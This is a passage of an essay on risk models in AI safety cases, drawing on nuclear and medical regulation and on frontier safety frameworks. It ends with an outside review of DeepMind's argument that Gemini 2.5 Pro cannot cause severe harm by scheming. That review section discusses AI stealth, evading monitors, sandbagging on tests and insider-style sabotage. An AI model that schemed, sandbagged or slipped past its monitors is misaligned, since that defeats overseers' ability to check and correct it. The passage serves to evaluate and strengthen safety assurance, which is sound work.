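Errors in calculation can be just as serious. The misuse safety case appears to have a misprint in its equation for the risk without the assistant. The equation uses p<sub>pre</sub>, the success curve for an unprotected assistant, but by the definitions it should use p<sub>none</sub>. A developer who used this equation in the example above would subtract £180 million from £60 million and get an uplift of minus £120 million. Safeguards never speed attackers up in this model, so the misprinted equation could never give an uplift above zero, and every assistant would pass.

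The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain such mistakes. Before an earlier collider in New York began operating, physicists put the chance that it would produce a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had around 30 steps, so if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The argument did have a flaw. It took the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence that such collisions are safe, but nobody could observe a universe in which their own planet had not survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out five years after the collider started running. Their corrected estimate was even lower, so the flaw did no harm in this case.

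### When doubt outweighs the estimate

Software engineers have derived a similar result without guessing how likely a failure is if the argument is wrong. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider an expert who has confidence 1 − x, and therefore doubt x, that a system fails on at most a fraction y of the occasions when someone needs it. They derive the highest chance of failure on a randomly chosen occasion that is consistent with this belief.

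In the worst case, if the claim is true, the failure rate is as high as the claim permits, which is y. If the claim is false, the system always fails, so its failure rate is 1. Weighting each rate by its probability gives

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

This is the formula of Ord and colleagues with P(X | not A) set to 1. Suppose the expert is 95% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000. Then x = 0.05 and y = 0.001, and the limit is

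0.05 + 0.001 − 0.00005 = 0.05095

or about one in 20. Almost all of it comes from the doubt. If engineers make the claim ten times stronger, with y = 0.0001, the limit only falls to 0.0501. If they halve the doubt instead, it falls to about 0.026.

Bishop and colleagues examined a kind of reasoning they had come across in the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its protection software was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, and the regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000. At one stage, people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident in the stronger claim, they could treat the weaker one as certain. By the formula, this would require 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim.

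The worst case is usually far too pessimistic, because people would soon notice software that fails every time. Even a short record of use without failure makes the estimate much less pessimistic. Suppose an expert is 95% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 2,000. At first, the worst-case chance that the next use fails is about one in 20. It falls to about one in 430 after ten uses without a failure, and to about one in 1,450 after 100. These uses have to be representative of real ones, and someone has to recognise every failure. An AI developer can collect such a record for ordinary mistakes, but cannot test its safeguards by letting attackers make 100 serious attempts to cause a catastrophe.

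### Two arguments that share an assumption

A developer can also try to reduce the doubt by adding a second argument for the same claim. This helps most if the second argument is likely to hold when the first one fails. For example, in a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, the first argument was that any tiny black holes would evaporate. The second was that if they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and then collisions in space would already have produced dangerous ones. The third was that if they lost their charge too, the survival of dense stars showed that they could not grow fast enough to threaten the Earth.

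Arguments about AI systems often share more than this. Suppose a developer argues that an AI agent is safe because it failed to sabotage research in tests designed to measure that ability, and also because it behaved well in a simulated workplace. Both arguments assume that the agent acts the same way when it is not being tested. The developer thinks there is an 8% chance that this assumption is false, and that each argument has a 2% chance of having some separate flaw.

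Each argument then has about a 10% chance of failing. If the two were independent, the chance that both fail would be 10% of 10%, or 1%. But the shared assumption can defeat both at once, so the real chance is

0.08 + 0.92 × 0.02 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0804

or about 8%. The second argument has reduced the doubt only from 10% to 8%.

*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) shows that a second argument adds less confidence the more likely its assumptions are to be false when the first argument's are. In the paper's example, each argument would justify 90% confidence if its assumptions were certain, but there is a 10% chance that they are false. One argument alone justifies 81% confidence. A second raises this to 89.1% if the chance that both sets of assumptions are false is 1%, and to 85.5% if that chance is 5%. If both sets are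 always false together, confidence stays at 81%.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied a more realistic case, again with made-up numbers. One argument was that the software had passed 4,602 tests without a failure. The other was a proof that it met its specification, the written description of what it should do. The tests are informative only if the testers can recognise a wrong response, and the proof is informative only if the specification is right. Someone who misunderstood the software's purpose could write the wrong specification and also accept wrong responses in the tests.

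In one version, the specification had a 20% chance of being wrong. If the testers' check was sound whenever the specification was wrong, the remaining doubt about the safety claim was 0.02%. If the check was always wrong in those cases, the doubt was 9.8%, more than 400 times as high. In a milder version, each argument alone left a doubt of 12%. The two together left 4.5%, so the second argument was well worth having, but multiplying the two doubts would have given only 1.4%.

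Littlewood and Wright found that a long run of tests without a failure can even reduce confidence in the software. Under some assumed beliefs, confidence fell from 99.6% to 67%, because the run made a faulty check seem more likely. They do not say whether real experts would ever hold such beliefs. But the worry is reasonable for AI, because a monitor that never raises an alert may be watching a well-behaved system, or it may be unable to see what the system is doing.

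Murray and colleagues note that simple methods of combining the claims in a safety case often assume that the claims are independent. A developer could instead list the assumptions behind each argument and look for any that appear twice or could fail for the same reason. Spending money on an argument with different assumptions may then reduce doubt more than spending it on strengthening an existing argument.

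### Is the chance of a flawed argument just guesswork?

The most obvious objection to the formula of Ord and colleagues is that nobody knows P(not A) or P(X | not A). They admit that accurate values are very unlikely to be available, and the values chosen greatly affect the answer. If P(not A) could be anywhere from one in 100 to one in 10,000, and P(X | not A) anywhere from one in ten to one in 10,000, the second term, which is their product, could be anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in 100 million.

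One statistical study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers in a large biomedical database would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong", and does not attribute this to bad intent. Neither source measures the error rate of AI safety cases, which is probably higher than that of biomedical papers because the methods are new and developers have a commercial interest in the result.

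A developer who leaves the term out is still guessing. Reporting one in a billion as the risk in effect assumes that a flawed argument would add nothing to it, which is hard to believe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues more generally that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities based on expert judgement. They have no alternative when doing nothing is one of the options.

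If the stated risk is one in a billion, a flaw in the model is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than that it is lower, because almost every other possible value is higher. If the stated risk is 50%, the error could just as easily be in either direction.

Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own method. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion is correct. The remaining 10% chance that the risk is one in a million still raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

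These replies show that the stated figure is too low, but they do not give a reliable replacement. The formula is more useful for working out what a developer would have to believe to meet a target. If the target is a one in ten million chance of catastrophe, and there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, then the chance of catastrophe given a flaw has to be below one in 100,000. A reviewer can then ask the developer to justify that number separately. If there is no good reason to believe it, the developer has not shown that the system meets the target.

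The developer can also reduce the number, for example by releasing the assistant to a few hundred vetted users. This limits the harm it can do even if the threat model is wrong, provided the vetting does not depend on the same mistake.

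## Who sets the purpose, and how strict should the check be?

All these calculations take the model's purpose and the threshold for acceptable risk as given. A developer who chooses both can pass the test by choosing easy ones. A threat model that leaves out organised groups is inadequate for judging the total risk of misuse. But if the developer narrows the purpose to judging the risk from lone novices, the same model may pass. Developers have a reason to do this, since an unreleased system earns them nothing.

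On the accuracy view, leaving out organised groups would count against the model whatever its stated purpose. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because the developer could also narrow the target by saying the model represents only lone novices, and then describe them very accurately. Under both standards, someone without a stake in the release has to ask whether the developer is answering the right question.

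### The case against letting developers choose

Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies have taken over respected terms from safety engineering and changed their meaning. They call this "safety revisionism" and are mainly worried about military uses of AI. In established fields, public bodies first settle how much risk people will tolerate, and a safety case then has to show that a system stays within that limit. For example, engineers rate safety functions on a four-level scale, and a company doesn't use its safety case to decide which level applies. At the strictest level, a function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

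Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind reversed this order by using a safety case to help set the target for its safeguards. They also criticise companies for promising to avoid "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a number, because nobody could then show that a company had missed its target.

Their example of doing this properly is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with estimating the risk, and that experts who also decide which risks are acceptable are a sign of autocracy. He did recommend a limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, based on the risks of everyday life, but recommending a limit is different from having the power to impose it.

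The complaint about who decides is stronger than the one about vocabulary, because a company could use every term correctly and still choose a lenient threshold. Goemans and colleagues left "unacceptable" risk undefined in their cyber template, so a developer using it can decide what is acceptable after seeing the test results.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long made a related criticism of safety cases in general. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour. Leveson would rather analysts looked for ways the system could be dangerous. Khlaaf and West consider this problem of confirmation bias long solved, because safety cases can include defeaters, which record doubts about the argument. That seems too optimistic, because being able to record doubts doesn't give a team with a release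 date any reason to look for them.

A sound statistical method can't protect against an analyst who repeats it until the result is favourable. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) warns its inspectors about this in its April 2026 guide, *Assurance of validity of data and models*. For example, an analyst might run a realistic reactor code 59 times to check that the temperature stays within its limit. If one run in 20 would exceed the limit, a single set of 59 runs has only about a 5% chance of passing, with no run over the limit. But an analyst who runs up to 14 sets has about a 50% chance of getting one that passes. If the analyst reports only that set, nobody can tell it from an honest result.

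ONR favours blind tests, in which analysts make their predictions without knowing the experimental results, but notes that such tests are rare. Its inspectors also check whether analysts have cherry-picked data or tuned their models to fit. Both can be legitimate, but the operator has to write down the reasons.

### How much evidence is enough?

Even when everyone agrees on the purpose, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this depends on "how serious a mistake would be". *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment* (Lusk and Elliott, 2022) discusses his example of a factory that checks a sample of belt buckles to decide whether the whole lot is sound. The factory needs stronger evidence if the buckles are for seat belts than if they are for trousers. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk".

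A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. Let p be the probability that the lot is defective, L the cost of accepting a defective lot and C the cost of rejecting a good one. The expected cost of accepting the lot is pL, and the expected cost of rejecting it is (1 − p)C. Accepting is cheaper if

p < C/(C + L)

Suppose that rejecting a good lot wastes £5,000. If a defective lot of trouser buckles would cost £10,000 in refunds, the factory should accept the lot as long as p is below one in three. If a defective lot of seat-belt buckles would cause £10 million of harm, p has to be below about one in 2,000.

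How strict the check should be also depends on whose losses count. Suppose that releasing a dangerous AI system would cause £10 billion of harm, of which the developer would bear £100 million. Withholding a safe system would cost the developer £100 million in lost sales. A developer who considers only its own losses would release the system if the probability that it is dangerous is below 50%. Counting the full £10 billion of harm lowers that limit to about 1%. If withholding a safe system would also cost the public £400 million, counting that loss too raises the limit to about 5%. The developer and the public can therefore disagree about whether to release a system even when they agree about the evidence.

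Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that a scientist cannot accept or reject a claim for every use at once. For example, a doctor deciding whether to vaccinate a child against polio needs better evidence that the vaccine contains no active virus than a vet deciding whether to vaccinate a monkey. Lusk and Elliott answer Jeffrey by extending Parker's account of adequacy from models to claims. On their account, a factory that makes buckles for seat belts and trousers should ask whether relying on the claim "this lot is sound" makes it very likely that the buckles will hold in a crash. It can consistently answer no to that question and yes to the corresponding one about trousers.

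### Can practical aims bias the answer?

Lusk and Elliott include "non-epistemic" aims in the purpose, which are aims other than finding the truth, such as speed, ease of use or protecting public health. They discuss a method that California tested for assessing toxic chemicals, which was much faster than the standard method but produced slightly more false positives and false negatives. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 chemicals on sale are toxic. A method that assesses 50 chemicals a year and detects 99% of the toxic ones among them will find about five in the first year. A method that assesses 500 a year and detects 90% will find about 45. If the purpose is to protect people from toxic chemicals, the less accurate method may be better.

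An AI developer couldn't use this argument to justify a hurried check before release. California's case depends on the chemicals already being on sale, so people are exposed to them during the assessment. An unreleased AI system does not expose the public in this way. The argument would apply better to a system already in use, where a rough test today might prevent more harm than a thorough one next year.

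Practical aims could lead to wishful thinking, and Lusk and Elliott agree that nobody should treat a claim as more probable because it would be convenient. On their account, practical aims help to determine what a model has to do, but only evidence can show whether the model does it. A developer who wants to release in March may reasonably require a test that takes less than a month. But that requirement doesn't make any test more reliable, and if no test that quick is reliable enough, the developer has no adequate test.

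This answer deals with wishful thinking but doesn't prevent people from choosing an easy purpose. Lusk and Elliott give the example of a finding that animals exposed to dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, develop cancer more often. The finding is adequate for a chemical company's own assessment if relying on it makes the company very likely to meet its sustainability goals, and adequate for federal regulation if the resulting rules are very likely to protect people's health. A company with undemanding goals could easily meet the first standard. Stating the purpose lets readers see which standard the company has met, but someone still has to insist on the second where public health is at stake.

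Some philosophers want to keep practical aims out of scientific assessment altogether. Gregor Betz argues that this protects democratic institutions and personal autonomy, which fits Starr's view of the technologist's role. But Heather Douglas points out that choices about the consequences of mistakes come up throughout an analysis. If scientists studying dioxins demand stronger statistical evidence before reporting a harm, they will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real harms. A regulator can't make every such choice for them, but it can set rules for how strict they must be.

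### How medical regulators match the check to the risk

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published such rules for models of medical devices in a standard called V&V 40. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on them in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (FDA, 2023), which covers models based on physics and other first principles. The FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies the main ideas to AI models that provide evidence about drugs. Both FDA documents contain recommendations, not legal requirements.

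A company first states the "question of interest", which is the question the model will help to answer. It then describes the "context of use", meaning what the model will do and what other evidence people will use alongside it. Next it rates two things:

- **Model influence:** how much the answer depends on the model compared with the other evidence.
- **Decision consequence:** how bad the outcome could be if the answer is wrong.

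Together these determine the "model risk", and the evidence for the model has to be stronger when the model risk is higher.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a drug has a side effect that can kill. Every participant in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, but the company now wants an AI model to predict who is at low risk and can go home. The model's influence is high because nothing else will inform this decision, and the consequence of a mistake is high because a participant could die away from medical help. In another example, an AI model checks images of vials to see whether they contain the right amount of a drug. The consequence of a mistake is also high, since the wrong amount could cause medication errors, but the model's influence is low because staff separately measure a sample from every batch.

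One model can need different levels of evidence for different uses. For example, Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, modelled the metal plates that surgeons use to hold broken ribs together. The model predicts how a plate will perform in a standard bending test. In one use, it is the only evidence that adding screw holes won't weaken the plate, while in the other it supplements physical tests of plates with new shapes.

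| Use of the model | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone which trial participants can go home | High | High | High |
| Checking vials that staff also sample | Low | High | Medium |
| Showing without new tests that extra holes are harmless | High | Medium | High-medium |
| Supporting physical tests of new plate shapes | Medium | Medium | Medium-medium |

The model risk then guides specific choices. In a 2024 webinar on the device guidance, FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan gave the example of how many physical samples a company should test its model against. The company could use one sample, several, or enough for a reliable statistical comparison, and a medium risk could justify using several. FDA recommends that companies explain before the study why their planned evidence would be enough, and ask the agency for comments. After the study, they have to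 judge again whether the evidence they obtained is enough.

Planning before the results are known makes it harder to choose a purpose that suits them. FDA also wants the question of interest to be precise and about the real world, not the model. Companies should rate the consequence of a wrong decision without considering the model's role, so they can't lower the rating by giving the model a modest role.

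They can still lower the influence rating by claiming that other evidence matters more than it does. Suppose the company in the drug trial says that a nurse will approve every decision to send someone home. This reduces the model's influence only if the nurse has other information and can really overrule the model, not if the nurse just reads the model's prediction and signs a form.

The method also relies on professional judgement. Park and Lee aimed for fairly high standards on most points, but they accepted the lowest grade for the number and range of test conditions because they used only one kind of bending test. This is defensible, since their question was about performance in that test. A patient would ask whether the plate will hold while they breathe and cough, which is a harder question. The test is an industry standard, so the easier question is not just one the manufacturer chose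 for convenience.

### What the UK's nuclear regulator expects of a model

ONR's principles require models only to be adequate. One principle is that "Theoretical models should adequately represent the facility and site", and another is that calculation methods should "adequately represent the physical and chemical processes taking place". ONR's 2026 consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, combines the two and narrows what a model must cover to "the aspects of the plant under consideration".

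But the first quality of a good safety case listed in the same draft is that it "accurately represents the plant, people and processes". These requirements are compatible, because a model may treat a three-dimensional pipe as two-dimensional while the safety case accurately states this simplification and explains why it doesn't matter. An AI developer could likewise use rough tiers of attacker in the threat model without telling readers that real attackers fall into tiers.

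ONR tells inspectors to find out what a calculation is for and which safety claim depends on it, and to be open-minded about simple models. They can accept a simplification if the model still represents the relevant processes adequately, if the result is suitably conservative, or if the simplification hardly affects the result. They should be wary of blanket statements that an assumption is conservative.

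ONR judges each application of a calculation method separately, rather than approving the method once and for all. Operators should validate their models for each application, with real-world data where possible. How much evidence they need depends on how important the calculation is, how new the method is and how close the result is to the limit. Inspectors also weigh the time, trouble and money that more evidence would take against the confidence it would add. If an operator repeatedly makes a model's assumptions less cautious, ONR treats this as a possible sign that the operator doesn't understand how the plant is ageing.

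An operator chooses its models and writes the argument in its safety case, but it can't escape these checks by choosing an easier purpose for the case as a whole. Its licence requires an adequate safety case, the law limits radiation doses, and an inspector independent of the operator and its suppliers judges the case. ONR can also hire contractors to repeat part of the analysis.

### What AI rules ask of risk models

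AI developers have much more freedom. Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose systems pose systemic risks can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, a document describing how they manage those risks. The code's safety chapter commits them to modelling each systemic risk with methods that are at least state of the art. But the companies write their own criteria for which risks are acceptable, which they must justify.

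California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. Fining developers for breaking their own commitments also gives them a reason to commit to less.

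Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, drawn largely from practice in industries like aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. For risk modelling, Meta scored 41% and xAI 31%, while the other ten scored between 4% and 29%. Meta did best because it describes specific threat scenarios and the steps that could lead from them to a catastrophe. No company published the probability or severity of the scenarios it had modelled, and none scored above 10% for using red-team findings to improve its risk models.

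The results for acceptable risk are the most relevant to who sets the purpose. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Several judge their risk partly by comparison with competitors. If each company may take the same risks as its least cautious rival, one company's decision can lower the standard for all of them.

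Companies can also make the task easier by leaving out risks or removing thresholds. Cohere excluded the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves, partly because it considered research on these risks immature. ONR's inspectors, by contrast, look harder at a claim when the uncertainty is large. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in cyber tests. The final version, published in August 2025, a month after Grok 4's release, no longer contained them. The timing doesn't prove a motive, but xAI could not have removed a threshold set by an outside regulator.

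These grades have limits. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written, so a company could score well while ignoring its excellent framework, or badly because it hadn't published its good practices. They used a demanding benchmark that they call aspirational. Their organisation, SaferAI, had also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

Some of the frameworks have changed since they were graded. Anthropic's grade applies to its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026. But Anthropic still writes its own commitments, and Google defines the capability levels at which it requires a safety case. Both companies have much more say over what they have to prove than a nuclear operator does.

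### When a model outlives its purpose

A purpose can also change without anyone deciding to make it easier. People build a model for one decision, find it useful and start relying on it for another. Suppose a developer has 20 AI systems, five of which are dangerous. It builds a quick test to decide which systems its staff should examine first. The test flags four of the five dangerous ones. The staff will examine all 20 eventually, so the missed system only has to wait longer. A year later, managers start releasing any system the test doesn't flag. The test is as accurate as before, but now they release the dangerous system it missed.

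This drift of purpose can happen even if neither the model nor its job changes. In the FDA's example of the drug vials, the AI model has little influence because staff also measure a sample from each batch. If the factory stops taking samples, the model becomes the only check, and the model risk rises from medium to high.

General tests of AI systems are especially easy to reuse in this way because their results seem to apply everywhere. Khlaaf and West contrast this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than vehicles in general. They argue that an AI system's success at puzzles or other generic tasks is weak evidence that a military commander can rely on it. The same caution applies to a customer who reuses a safety case that Google DeepMind wrote for its own decisions.

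A stated context of use helps people notice the change. The developer of a threat model could write: "The safety team uses this model, together with red-team results, to decide whether to release the system through our own website. It covers attackers without expert skills, but not organised groups or the release of the system's weights." A manager who later wants to release the weights can see that the model doesn't support this decision. Park and Lee similarly limit their model to titanium rib plates of certain shapes in one bending test. Anyone who wants to use it beyond those limits has to provide new evidence.

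The statement won't help if nobody reads it, or if its author makes it broad enough to cover almost anything. Someone also needs the authority to stop a use that falls outside it. In the nuclear industry, ONR can question each new application. An AI developer could get some of the same protection by requiring an independent reviewer to compare every new use with the original statement and check whether the other evidence listed there still exists.

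## How did the simplifications in a published AI safety case stand up to outside review?

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which it argued that Gemini could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims that conflict with its developer's intentions. Six outside reviewers found that several of the simplified models in the argument were too vague to check or had little evidence behind them. They reported their findings in April 2026 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues).

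DeepMind's argument concerns two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is an AI system's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, together with the ability to use that knowledge. In outline, the argument is:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
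2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. So it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first premise is a threat model, which DeepMind supported with published research and a comparison between AI systems and employees. DeepMind based the second on the AI model's poor results on proxy tasks.

DeepMind's safety case holds if the model lacks at least one of the two abilities. But DeepMind tested both with the same kind of task, so a single flaw in the testing could hide both.

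### How the reviewers worked

Each reviewer spent about a day a week on the project for three months, and together they spent roughly four person-months. They used Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its top-level claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers first read the safety case separately to avoid influencing one another. They then checked the logic step by step, wrote their own description of the system, assessed the test results and looked for counter-examples. Following Leveson's advice, they tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

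The reviewers had already noted many of their eventual findings as doubts on first reading, a week after studying the method. This suggests that even a short outside reading can be worthwhile, although reviewers with more experience of AI and safety engineering spotted more problems. With closer contact, the reviewers could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing information, but they spent much of their time filling the gaps themselves.

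### What DeepMind left undescribed

DeepMind's top-level claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Read literally, this covers every route to severe harm, but the argument covers only scheming. The reviewers also could not tell exactly what system the claim was about, where it would run or how much harm counted as severe.

The reviewers' own description of an AI system in use had 11 components, including the language model, the system's memory, its tools, the monitors and the people who approve its work. By their account, DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. The other components can add to what the model can do. For example, a model that cannot work out where it is running may not need to if its instructions already contain that information.

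DeepMind said that the case applied to "internal deployment". This could mean DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. The same error by an AI coding assistant would matter far more in Android than in a research prototype.

In a separate paper, DeepMind had defined severe harm as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers therefore had to set their own, and they chose losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. A company should not decide alone how much harm society will tolerate, but DeepMind could still have stated what level of harm its argument covered.

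A reviewer needs these details to judge either accuracy or fitness for purpose.

DeepMind expected the case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. The reviewers wanted a clearer expiry condition, because the argument relied on the model lacking abilities such as situational awareness and good planning. These abilities also make an AI system more useful, so DeepMind's engineers were probably improving some of them. A developer in this position could name the test result that would end the safety case early.

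### Are AI systems like employees?

DeepMind set the stealth requirement so high by analogy with human employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging or taking over the companies they work for, so an AI system under similar oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans. DeepMind described its evidence for this as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph, which they called an intuitive analogy.

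The analogy works only if ordinary oversight prevents severe harm by insiders, if companies oversee AI systems at least as closely as staff, and if AI systems resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight. DeepMind had itself given reasons to doubt the last two conditions. Economic pressure could lead companies to oversee AI systems less closely than staff, and AI systems can act much faster than people.

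The reviewers used two accidents to challenge the claim about ordinary oversight. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. By Microsoft's count, it affected 8.5 million devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*). The reviewers put the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more, but the headline of the article they cite gives £2.3 billion as the most the outage could cost the country. Worldwide losses probably still exceeded the reviewers' $1 billion threshold.

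The other accident happened at Knight Capital, an American trading firm that had installed new code incorrectly. On 1 August 2012, its system sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million, according to the US financial regulator, the SEC (2013). Staff had received 97 automated emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

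Neither accident required stealth. The CrowdStrike accident is a counter-example to the literal claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The Knight Capital accident is not, because its loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm.

Accidents are also an imperfect guide to sabotage. Suppose a company's checks catch 999 of every 1,000 harmful changes. If its staff make 5,000 harmful mistakes a year, about five will get through, but a saboteur who makes a single attempt has only a one in 1,000 chance of success. So an accident can show that ordinary checks sometimes fail badly, but not that they would fail to stop most saboteurs. This defence of DeepMind's analogy is weaker for AI systems because, as DeepMind had also acknowledged, they may have many more opportunities to cause harm than an employee.

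A case of deliberate wrongdoing would be a better test. The reviewers briefly mention Société Générale, the French bank that lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader concealed unauthorised bets. Because DeepMind had not defined "top human-level stealth", it could reply that this trader, or anyone else who succeeded, was exceptionally stealthy, and no example would count against its premise.

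The requirement for situational awareness, which DeepMind presented as expert consensus, had a similar weakness. The reviewers concluded that the research DeepMind cited shows situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but does not establish that a "basic" level is the minimum for severe harm. One of the two main sources also discusses ways AI training can go wrong without any situational awareness.

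### What the tests could support

The reviewers judged each test result by asking whether it was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. The table gives their verdicts.

| Ability | Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | The tasks reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| Stealth | The model does worse than humans on the tasks | Moderate |
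| Stealth | The model lacks the stealth of the most skilled humans | Weak |
| Situational awareness | The model fails the tasks | Moderate |
| Situational awareness | A model that fails the tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| Situational awareness | The model lacks enough situational awareness to cause severe harm | Weak |

The claims with moderate support are mostly about performance on the tasks. DeepMind's conclusion depends on the claims about what the model could do in real use, and those claims have only weak support.

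The reviewers gave no numbers because they thought any would be too subjective, but invented ones can show how the same result supports one claim better than another. Take the narrow claim that the model does not reliably do what the situational awareness tasks require. Suppose the model has a 95% chance of failing a set of tasks if this claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Failure is then 4.75 times as likely if the claim is true, so someone who was 50% confident in the claim beforehand should be about 83% confident after the model fails.

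The broader claim is that the model lacks basic situational awareness in real use. If this is true, the chance that it fails the tests is still 95%. But a model with situational awareness could also fail because it is bad at using tools, is sandbagging, or gains its awareness over many sessions while the tests mostly cover one. If these possibilities make its chance of failure 60%, the same result raises confidence in the broader claim from 50% to only about 61%.

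The number of tests was also misleading. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tasks had the same basic design, in which the model had to notice that it could not finish its work without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. If each failure is 1.6 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, 11 independent failures would multiply the odds in the claim's favour by 1.6<sup>11</sup>, or about 176, while three would multiply them by 1.6<sup>3</sup>, or about four.

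The reviewers found two of the five stealth tasks informative. One tested whether the model could conceal what it had done, and the other whether it could get forbidden content past a monitor. A model with the stealth of the most skilled humans should have done better on both. A long strategic task provided weaker evidence because even a stealthy model would fail it if it were bad at planning. In another task, AI models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection, although the reviewers thought the task measured persuasion more than stealth.

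More tests of the same kind might not be enough. The reviewers argue that a system capable of severe harm typically needs a failure probability of around one in a billion, which nobody can demonstrate by testing alone. Even if every trial were independent and realistic, DeepMind would need about three billion trials without a failure to be 95% confident of such a low rate. Some safety-critical systems, including the protection software at Sizewell B, have not had to meet so strict a target. But DeepMind set no target, so nobody could say how much evidence would have been enough.

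### Did the reviewers apply the wrong standard?

DeepMind had raised many of these doubts itself. The reviewers list 20 defeaters in their check of the argument's logic and mark ten of them as already noted by DeepMind. Those ten are mainly about whether companies would oversee AI systems as well as they oversee people, and whether the tests were reliable and relevant. Most of the ten that the reviewers added are about the scope of the top-level claim, whether severe harm requires both abilities, and how the model DeepMind tested differs from the system people would use. These are mostly doubts about the structure of DeepMind's simplified models, which a developer cannot resolve by repeating the same tests more carefully.

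DeepMind listed doubts about its safety case but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted them as residual doubts, but found no estimate of the risk they posed and no explanation of why that risk was acceptable.

DeepMind may also never have meant the case to justify a deployment. Google cited it in the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but described its approach to misalignment as exploratory in a later version of its safety framework. The reviewers could not tell which purpose DeepMind had in mind and listed 14 possibilities, including supporting a deployment decision, encouraging further research and heading off regulation.

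The reviewers decided to judge the safety case by the standards for a deployment decision. On Parker's account of adequacy, that choice could determine the verdict. A rough comparison with employees may be good enough for a research paper that proposes new tests and invites others to improve them, but it is not good enough for deciding that an AI system is safe to use throughout Google.

The review therefore supports the conclusion that DeepMind needed better evidence for its simplifications if it relied on this case to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers did not try to show that the model was dangerous. They praised DeepMind's clear argument and thoughtful tests, and they regarded the gaps as typical of the field.

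One review of one case cannot show how common such gaps are. DeepMind was also unusually open about its argument, which gave the reviewers more to criticise. A developer that publishes only a vague assurance might get an easier review, even if its reasoning is worse. The reviewers worry that published criticism could discourage companies from sharing their safety cases.

### Starting from hazards

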